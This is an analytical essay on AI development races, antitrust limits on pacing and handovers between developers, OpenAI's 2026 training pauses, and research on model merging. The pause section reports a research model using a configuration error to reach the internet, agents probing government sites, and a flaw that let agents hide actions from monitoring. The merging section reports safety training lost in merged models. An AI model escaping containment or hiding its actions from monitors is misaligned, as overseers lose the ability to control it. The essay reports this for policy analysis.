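By slowing down, the leader risks losing about 0.1 to gain 0.5, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will too. If it thinks the chance is lower, it will race, and the rival will race as well.

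Fudenberg and Koh do not model communication, but it could decide which equilibrium occurs, as in the simpler two-equilibrium game described earlier. The firms need no contract, because once both expect restraint, neither gains by breaking it. But without exchanging information, they might not form that expectation, so a ban on such exchanges could leave them racing. They could still announce their intentions publicly, though the subscribers who sued four developers in September treated public statements as evidence of a pact.

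If the chance of a disaster is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms would not sign a pact to slow down even if the law allowed it, because each earns more when both race. The race would still be dangerous for everyone else, since a 2.4 percent chance each year amounts to a 38 percent chance within 20 years. Only a law, or a duty to pay for harm to others, would make these firms hold back.

Firms also have to start holding back early. In the example, two evenly matched firms that have passed the threshold will stop only if safety can catch up within about two and a half years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, although each would have preferred to avoid that position.

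### Seeing the rival in time

In the cases above, each firm sees the other's progress at once. Real developers use new models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly stops holding back then gains a lead, which it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing.

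How much this matters depends on the hazard. In the example, pacing remains an equilibrium with any lag if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. The longest tolerable lag is 12 years at 4.5 percent, 21 months at 3 percent, and four months at 2.6 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Since the real hazard is unknown, nobody can tell developers how much secrecy would still allow pacing.

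This part of the model assumes that a capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face attack contradicts that assumption, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased AI model. If unreleased AI models are dangerous too, secret racing is less attractive than the model implies, but the danger also begins before a rival can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can see clearly what the other is doing, it knows that its rival will notice if it stops and can then stop too, so the firms cannot race forever in equilibrium. If each firm's information about the other is very noisy, they can race forever in equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. Trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational, has a comparable effect. With low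 trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race can become more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. In their model, however, developers choose once and cannot respond to what they later see. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if developers have time to respond to each other's actions.

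An outside evaluator that follows a developer's internal work could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests frontier models. If the evaluator published its findings, rivals could also avoid some of the legal risk of telling each other about unreleased capabilities.

In the worked case, the two kinds of ban would have these effects:

| Hazard per year | What the firms do | Ban on contracts | Ban on exchanging information |
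|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race, and would refuse a pact | No effect | No effect |
| 2.5% to 5%, short lag | Race or hold back, depending on what they expect | Little effect | May lead them to race |
| 2.5% to 5%, lag too long | Race, though both would rather hold back | Rules out penalties for secret racing | Rules out inspection that would shorten the lag |
| Above 5% | Can hold back without help, if they start close to the threshold | Little effect | Little effect |

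### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on whether people restrain themselves in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed 338 of them. Each participant received £2 and could earn a bonus of up to £5. In every round, an unsafe choice earned more than a safe one, whatever the opponent did. The player who was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race.

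The table shows the three levels of maximum risk, which applied to a player who made only unsafe choices. The payoffs are for a race of average length (nine rounds), and the last column covers choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
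| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the 90 percent risk level, unsafe play was disastrous when both players chose it, yet they still chose it more often than not. One reason is that even a tiny lead won the whole prize. A player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds against an opponent who was always safe ran only a 10 percent risk and could expect 99 points instead of 59. A small lead seldom earns this much in markets, so the game probably exaggerates the temptation.

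The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher-risk groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. Its members made more unsafe choices, but 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the groups were not closely matched.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices. Players who were behind tended to make more unsafe choices mainly when both players had just been safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis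 (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

If people mostly copy their opponents, care could spread as haste does, and the first moves would matter a great deal. That fits the idea that expectations determine which of two equilibria occurs. But the experiment doesn't test Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the players faced no risk of a shared disaster.

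Paid participants are poor substitutes for companies in other ways too. They played against a stranger for about 20 minutes for a few pounds, whereas a company has investors, lawyers and a board, and will meet the same rivals again. But participants had better information than developers do, since they saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They were still unsafe more than half the time, so watching a rival is not enough to produce restraint. Because no group could talk or make promises, the experiment can't show how much a ban on communication would matter.

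### When rules and promises help

The Anh Han, one of the two researchers behind the experiment, had earlier worked on models in which developers copy what has succeeded for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs and gradually adopt the strategies that earn the most. A hasty developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*.

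In a short race, the final prize matters far more than sales along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are careful or both are hasty, but hasty ones get it *s* times as fast if no setback happens. Developers therefore do better when both are hasty than when both are careful if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, that is, if the chance of a setback, *p*, is below 1 − 1/*s*.

Care spreads by imitation only when the risk is much higher. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a hasty one. A hasty developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a hasty one, and gets it sooner, but risks losing it. If the two kinds of rival are equally likely, care does better when ½ is greater than 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

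If haste makes development 1.5 times as fast, the formulas give three zones:

- Below a risk of 33 percent, developers choose haste and are better off for it. A rule against haste would be too restrictive here.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they choose haste although all would gain from care. This is the only zone in which a safety rule helps them.
- Above 78 percent, they choose care anyway, and a rule adds little.

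The three risks in the experiment, 10, 60 and 90 percent, fall into these three zones, but participants' behaviour differed much less between them than the model suggests. Having more competitors widens the middle zone, because at least one is more likely to be hasty and win. In a long race, income from ordinary sales matters more than the prize. Developers may then be more careful than is good for their own earnings, and a strict safety rule would make this worse.

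These warnings about excessive regulation apply only if the developers bear all the damage themselves. Suppose that each setback also did outsiders damage worth ten times the prize. Having every developer rush would then be better overall only if the risk was below about 3 percent, instead of 33 percent. For catastrophic harms, the range of risk levels at which a safety rule is too restrictive almost disappears.

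Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a remedy that doesn't require knowing the risk. Two developers may promise each other to take precautions. A developer that breaks its promise suffers a penalty that slows its work, while one that never promised may be hasty without punishment. When the risk is low, most developers decline to promise and carry on. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to be careful with a partner that has promised, be hasty with one that has not, and punish a partner that cheats. At higher risks, developers are careful without promising anything. Developers therefore take roughly the right amount of care at each level of risk.

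The agreement is "voluntary" in that developers choose whether to join, but once they join, their promise is binding. If punishing a partner slows the punisher too much, some developers make promises and break them. In this model, developers need agreements when risks are intermediate, and a law that banned binding safety agreements would remove this remedy. A public authority could impose the penalties instead of the partner, with similar results, but the two developers would still have to make the promise to each other.

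Competition between real firms is also less even than in these models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models networks where a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Developers in these networks rush less often at almost every level of risk, and they need less regulation. When every developer has the same small number of competitors, the network makes hardly any difference. The result may apply to the many companies that build AI products, but it gives little reason to expect restraint at the frontier, where a handful of developers all compete with one another.

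### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a developer will stop some work on its own. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

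During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and the company made repairs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement that frontier training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

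The September pause looks somewhat like pacing. OpenAI's models had become too capable for its security, so it stopped training until it thought its security had caught up. But OpenAI made that judgement itself. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

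OpenAI had reasons to stop that were unrelated to restraining a race. Its agents had entered other organisations' systems, which exposed it to lawsuits and official investigations, and even a developer without rivals would want to repair such a fault. The pause also did it little competitive harm, since by Gan's formula an 11-day delay would worsen a developer's odds against a rival by only about 3 percent. The pauses are evidence that a developer will stop briefly to deal with a danger that is already hurting it, but they are weak evidence about whether it would slow down for a year to reduce a danger it shares with everyone. The signatories of the July staff petition may well be right that no company can bear a delay that long alone.

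The pauses also don't show how rivals respond to restraint. Developers keep their training schedules secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's competitors slowed down, carried on or tried to take advantage of the delay. The pauses therefore don't test Gan's estimate that restraint by one of three developers achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would.

Rivals would have found it difficult to follow OpenAI's example. The company restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, twice the length of the pause itself, a competitor that relied on public statements would have thought training was still paused. Anthropic wanted proof of other developers' restraint before it slowed down, and an 11-day pause whose end was announced so late gave it little to verify. Competition law did not prevent OpenAI from stopping, but for a mutual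 pause the companies would have needed prompt notice of when it began and ended, and some proof that training had stopped.

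## What is lost if a developer cannot hand its work to a rival?

A developer that pauses by itself keeps its chips and staff, and can return to the race within days, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Handing its work to a rival takes it out of the race for good. If the rival is careful and no longer has to hurry, both companies may gain, and a law that blocks the handover makes a catastrophe more likely. But the developer could choose the wrong rival and have no way to correct the mistake.

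### OpenAI's promise

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wanted to keep the last stage of development from becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

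OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or how likely it is to succeed. By default, OpenAI would decide, although it has the most to lose if a rival qualifies. A board that believes OpenAI is ahead never has to assess rivals, because the promise to help one applies only if that rival is close to building AGI first. OpenAI also did not explain which project it would help if two were equally close.

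It is also unclear who decides what counts as AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, which gave both companies a commercial reason to settle the question. Under terms changed in April 2026, the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there". If he is right, the promise has already lapsed, since no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI.

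"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to giving away every chip. "Stop competing" might require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, or only to stop training stronger models. Stopping that training would largely end a race, and OpenAI would give up much less than if it withdrew ChatGPT.

### The promise after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to pursue its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment. The new structure remained in place after a jury rejected a lawsuit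 by Elon Musk in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, treats this as a renewed promise to stop and assist, but says it would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. OpenAI has since stopped emphasising the promise. Altman (2026) did not repeat it in the five principles he set out in *Our principles*. He expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which sounds more like pacing development than handing over work. OpenAI (2026) said in June that these five principles guided its work. The promise remains published policy, but a court would be unlikely to order OpenAI to keep it.

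Shareholders could object to a handover, but the memorandum limits their influence. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. This rule arguably covers a handover meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the directors treated the handover as an ordinary business decision, they could consider investors' interests too. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh those interests.

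The company needs the Foundation's approval to sell any material assets, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The Foundation can therefore block a handover and enforce part of the "stop". The memorandum gives it no express power to make the company assist a rival, but it could replace directors who refused to do so. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

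The Foundation also has financial reasons to keep competing. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A stock market listing would add investors who bought their shares for profit. Bloomberg's *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but that Altman ruled out listing before 2027.

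### The merger talks of November 2023

After its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI discussed something close to a handover, a merger with Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger would probably have put Amodei in charge, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", which the institute suspects were the companies' agreements with their investors.

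Sutskever also testified that other directors were much more supportive and that one of them, Helen Toner, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed his account. It is fairly well established that the talks took place, but less clear who wanted the merger and why it failed.

The merger talks between OpenAI's board and Anthropic are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would keep its Charter promise. The board had just removed OpenAI's chief executive and needed a replacement, so it had a reason to approach Anthropic whether or not Anthropic was close to AGI. The talks are also weak evidence about competition law, because they ended before any authority could have reviewed a merger.

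### What would have to change hands

A working handover involves more than copying a model:

- Weights are easy to copy, but the giver still has its own copy unless it deletes it and lets someone check. A leading developer may also have little use for the weights of a weaker model.
- Training code is often specific to the giver's chips and software. Records of failed experiments and known faults might help the receiver more.
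- Computing power often belongs to cloud companies, which would have to accept a new customer. By Gan's formula, a receiver that doubled the power it used for capability research would advance about 40 percent faster, so a handover meant to improve safety needs a condition on how the receiver uses the chips.
- Staff can refuse to move. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. Researchers who dislike the receiver could also start a new competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.
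- Security must be at least as good at the receiver as at the giver, because thieves now have two places to look for the same secrets.

Developers that planned ahead could transfer safety findings and chips first, and the model weights only after the receiver had passed a security inspection. A board that started planning during a crisis would have only days for this work.

### A share in the winner's prize

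An example with invented numbers shows when a developer would gain from handing its work to a rival. The developer has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and its only rival has a 70 percent chance. The chance of survival is 60 percent while they race, so the developer expects 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. If a handover raises the chance of survival to 90 percent, a share *s* of the rival's prize is worth 90*s*, so the developer gains if its share is more than 20 percent.

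The rival expects 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42 from the race. After the handover it expects to keep 90(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share it gives away, so it gains if *s* is less than about 53 percent. Any share between 20 and 53 percent makes both companies better off, because the handover makes the prize more likely to exist.

| Survival after the handover | Smallest share the giver accepts | Largest share the receiver would pay |
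|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 16% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 26% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% |

The two companies will probably disagree about who is ahead. If a handover raises survival to 90 percent, they can still agree on a share as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning the race add up to less than 150 percent. If it raises survival only to 70 percent, a total above 117 percent prevents a deal.

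If the law forbids compensation, a developer that cares only about its own prize would lose 18 by handing over its work and get nothing in return, so it stays in the race. A developer that also values its rival's success might still hand over. If *e* is enmity as Armstrong and colleagues use the term, racing is worth 18 + 42(1 − *e*) to the developer and an unpaid handover is worth 90(1 − *e*), so it hands over without payment only if *e* is below 0.625. OpenAI's Charter offered help without mentioning payment, which makes sense only if OpenAI's enmity towards a careful rival was fairly low.

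A third developer makes a deal harder. Suppose that evenly matched developers care only about a prize of 100, and that their chances of survival are those in Gan's scenario (25 percent with three racing, 47 percent with two). Each developer would expect about 8 if all three raced. If one handed its work to a rival and left, the two that remained would each expect about 24. The developer that left would need about 35 percent of the receiver's prize to be no worse off. But the third developer would also gain about 15 without giving up any of its own prize, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to leave.

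### Where the law could block it

American law is strictest about the simplest version of this deal, in which one company leaves the market in return for part of the other's income. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that taught bar exam courses had competed in Georgia until one withdrew in return for a fee per student and a share of the other's revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. A developer may still decide on its own to leave the race, but without an agreement it cannot count on being paid.

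A developer can be paid in the normal way if the rival buys the whole company, but merger control then applies. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets if the effect may be substantially to lessen competition. Companies must report large deals to the FTC and the Department of Justice and usually wait 30 days, and a full investigation can take many months. There are so few frontier developers that the authorities could easily challenge a purchase of one by another. A safety benefit alone would not justify the purchase. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an anticompetitive merger on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". Companies may defend a merger by proving that the company being bought is about to fail, but a developer with a 30 percent chance of winning would not meet that test.

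A rival that hires a developer's staff and licenses its models might still face a merger review. When Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, a smaller developer, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated the deal as a merger but cleared it.

The authorities would have good reason to examine a handover closely, because a rival's bid for control can look much like a handover for safety. In February 2025, a consortium led by xAI made a formal offer for OpenAI, six months after Musk had sued the company, according to testimony by OpenAI's chair reported by Hairsine. With two years' warning, as in the Charter's trigger, a review lasting several months would be tolerable. The delay would matter more in a takeoff as fast as Gan's 18 months.

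Export rules are the main obstacle if the receiver is foreign, but they can also affect domestic transfers. Under American rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national is exporting it, even inside the United States. Two developers in San Francisco might therefore need licences before some of their foreign researchers could work on the transfer.

Directors of an ordinary company would probably breach their duties to shareholders if they gave its assets away, and in Delaware they need a shareholder vote to sell substantially all of its assets. A 20 percent share in the winner would be much easier to defend as a fair price for those assets. Directors therefore have a legal reason to seek compensation, but under the Sherman Act a developer can't be paid only to leave the market. A full merger is the clearest way to comply with both company law and the Sherman Act, but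 it also concentrates the most power.

### A single project or a common delay

Governments could avoid some of these obstacles by organising a joint project themselves, but the proposals have different aims. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and would end the race among its members. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. That programme would intensify the race between countries.

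The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its "Plan A", decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones it from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as giving the world time to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a podcast interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, discussed how the two countries could reach an agreement. Plan A is mainly an agreement between states on how fast to develop AI, so it does not require a company to choose which of its rivals deserves its work.

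| Proposal | What developers do | Who has control | Competition that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover under the Charter | One stops and helps another | The receiving company | Any other developers, at home or abroad |
| Publicly funded project (UChicago Harris) | Carry on beside it | The government that pays | Private companies, perhaps more careful |
| American crash programme | Work under government contracts | The US government | Other countries |
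| Multinational consortium | Stop advanced work outside it | Member states | States that refuse to join |
| Plan A | Slow down | The US and Chinese governments | Secret projects |

One company could also become the only AI developer left without anyone's consent. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about a possible outcome in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors that run AI. If developers believe a race could end this way, an agreed handover with conditions looks better to them.

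### The case against one surviving project

OpenAI's founders feared that one person might control AGI. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died. Musk replied that he might pass it on to his children. He also wanted total control at first and promised to reduce it over time, but Altman doubted that he would, because leaders of successful companies rarely give up power. The same doubt applies to any developer that receives a rival's work and promises to share power once it has won. OpenAI also pledged in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so keeping its promise to assist a rival might mean breaking this pledge.

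Separate developers act as checks on each other, and a merger would end that. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because two companies had the skills to do it. A researcher who thinks one company is reckless can take a job at another, and a regulator can ask why one developer's precautions are weaker than its rival's. If the work were merged into a single project, people who disagreed with it would have no rival developer to join, and outsiders would have no other developer to compare it with.

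A developer could also misjudge the rival it hands its work to. In the earlier example, suppose that the chance of survival after a handover is 90 percent if the rival is as careful as it seems, but only 30 percent if it is not. If the developer is as likely to be wrong about the rival as right, the overall chance of survival is 60 percent, no better than in the race. Reputation is a poor guide, because even directors who worked with Altman disagreed about whether they could trust him. A careful project can also become less careful later. In 2023 OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely", but The Conversation reports that the word was gone from the tax filing the company released in November 2025.

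A developer could limit these dangers by handing over less. It might stop training stronger models and lend its chips and safety researchers to the receiver, but keep its model weights and the right to take the chips back if outside evaluators found the receiver careless. The receiver would get less help, and the giver could return to the race. Competition authorities would worry less about consolidation, but if the receiver paid the giver to stop, a court might still treat the deal as the kind of agreement the Supreme Court condemned in *Palmer*.

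## Do safe parts from different developers make a safe whole?

Developers can also combine their work while all of them stay in business. If each builds a limited part that others can check, and the parts work together, no developer has to build a complete general system alone. A ban on combining parts could then lead every developer to build a complete system itself. But parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, in which case a ban may protect people. Whether it helps depends largely on whether anyone can test the combination before people use it.

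### The case for building from parts

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, and argues against picturing it as a single mind with goals of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A program that translates a document and then stops fits this definition, but an agent told to increase a company's profits indefinitely does not. Together the services could do whatever a general system could, although no single service could.

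Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* applies the idea to large decisions. If one powerful agent makes and carries out the plans, its goals are internal, its plans may be unreadable, and people have to control a system that may deceive them. In an "open agency", people set the goal, several AI systems propose plans, others look for faults in them, people choose a plan, and other systems carry it out in limited steps. Such an agency might work better with several developers, because a planner and a checker from different companies are less likely to have the same flaw.

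Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself. In their example, an agent that has to produce a financial report gets a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, and then writes the summary. Frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialised agents and connect them.

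Tomašev and colleagues think a network like this may be easier to govern than a single general system, because overseers can watch and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. They propose that every agent have a registered owner and leave a deposit before taking on risky work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the agents if, for example, transactions between them suddenly surged.

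If these advantages are real, a ban on combining parts is harmful because it favours the developer that owns a complete system. But developers would probably not stop building complete systems if combining were allowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already free to buy narrower models, but they build and sell general ones because one product that does many jobs attracts many customers. A ban would probably hurt small developers most, since a company with one good part needs other companies' parts to make it useful.

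Building from parts could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler says that services are the short path to superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork AGI could arise without anyone intending it and go unrecognised for a time. A developer that deliberately builds a modular system can include safeguards from the start, but a network that grows through thousands of separate purchases has no designer to do this.

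Critics make the more basic objection that services powerful enough to matter may include at least one system as hard to control as the general agent they were supposed to replace. Dividing the work would then leave the control problem unsolved in that system.

### How model merging works

The most literal way to combine two models is to merge their weights. Suppose two engineers start with copies of the same base model. One trains a copy to do mathematics, and the other trains a copy to refuse harmful requests. The difference between a copy's weights after training and the base model's weights is its task vector. An invented model with only three weights shows the arithmetic:

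| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Refusal model | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Refusal task vector | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two models | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 |
| Base model plus both task vectors | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Averaging keeps half of each change. Adding the task vectors keeps all of a change when only one model made it. Refusal training lowered the third weight, but the other model's change raised it by more, so the weight is higher in both merged models than in the base model.

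Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, give the general formula:

merged weights = base weights + Σ λ*f*(τ).

Here τ is a task vector, and λ is a number that sets its weight. The function *f* is an optional step that might discard small changes or resolve conflicts between models. Merging takes little compute because it needs no further training, and public websites offer tens of thousands of merged models.

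Merging works only if a given weight has the same function in both models. For example, a network might have two units that each multiply the input by a weight and pass on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. The network outputs the sum. With weights of 2 and −2, an input of 3 gives 6 + 0 = 6. With weights of −2 and 2, it gives 0 + 6 = 6, and the two networks also give the same output for every other input. But averaging the two networks' weights makes both weights 0, so the merged network always returns 0.

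Copies of one base model usually avoid this problem, because further training leaves most units with roughly the same function. The units of separately trained models do not line up. Engineers can sometimes match them before averaging, but this usually requires networks of the same shape. Competing developers' frontier models have different starting points and probably also differ in the number and size of their layers and in how they divide up text. Many weights in one model would then have no counterpart in the other. Most frontier developers also keep their weights secret.

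OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not usefully merge their current models even if they became one company. They would first have to train a common base model, which is a form of joint development. Most of the evidence on merging so far concerns small models with public weights.

### Whether merged models keep their safety training

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular ways of merging models and found that merged models acquire the original models' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. They proposed generating artificial safety examples and using them to decide how to combine the models.

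Ma and colleagues later made 120 merged models from three base models. To each base model, they added either a mathematics skill or an uncensored model (one that no longer refuses harmful requests), using four methods at five strengths. They gave each merged model 400 harmful prompts and counted a response as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

| Base model | Harmful responses before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored model |
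|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The four methods gave nearly the same results, so the choice of models to merge mattered far more than the choice of method. Adding a harmless skill did not make the two base models with strong safety training less safe, but it did make the one with weaker training less safe. The apparent improvement from adding mathematics was mostly a scoring error, chiefly on prompts about copyright. Fixed prompts are also an incomplete test, because merged models that looked equally safe on them differed greatly in how well they withstood deliberate attacks.

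A merged model can lose safety training even if both of the original models had it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Google model to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale. They trained another copy to refuse requests that try to trick it into giving harmful answers. They then merged the two copies with equal weight, using four methods.

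| Model | Rates harm correctly | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 29% | 93% |
| Harm-rating copy | 77% | 1% | 100% |
| Refusal copy | 1% | 88% | 74% |
| The four merged models | 1–13% | 81–85% | 73–81% |

The merged models still refused harmful requests but could no longer rate them on the four-level scale, where random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the copies had not learned opposite things. But the refusal training used about 29 times as many examples as the rating training and changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much, so its changes usually overrode the rating changes where the two conflicted.

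When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same number of examples, three of the methods still scored no more than 10.5 percent on rating harm. The fourth reached 20 percent, but refused only 29 percent of harmful requests. The difference in dataset size therefore explains only part of the result. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of skills, so larger models may behave differently. But it shows that two developers could each test their own safety training, merge the models and lose one of the two protections. If they then tested only for refusals, they would not notice that the merged model had become worse at rating harm.

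Other work is more encouraging. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, made specialist models safer while keeping them useful by mixing in the task vector of a safety-trained model. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective method that merges in safety-trained layers only where a specialist's layers depart from safe behaviour. Both methods need a safety-trained model with the same structure as the specialist, which rival frontier developers could not supply to each other.

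Merging may also affect a model's tendency to write harmful text more than its knowledge of hazardous subjects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested two tuned models after merging them partway back towards their base models. The merged models' safety scores for toxic language fell to about the level of the base models, but their scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

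### What rival developers can combine instead

Distillation trains one model using only another's outputs, so it works between models with different structures. The trained model may learn to give the same answers to ordinary questions without learning when to refuse, so its developer has to test it as a new model.

A router is software that sends each request to one of several models. It might send simple questions to a cheap model and questions about medicines to a medical one. Each model keeps its own safeguards, but a request is protected only by the safeguards of the model that receives it.

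Agents can also call one another, as in the financial report. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that these standards will help create a new layer of the economy in which agents trade with each other.

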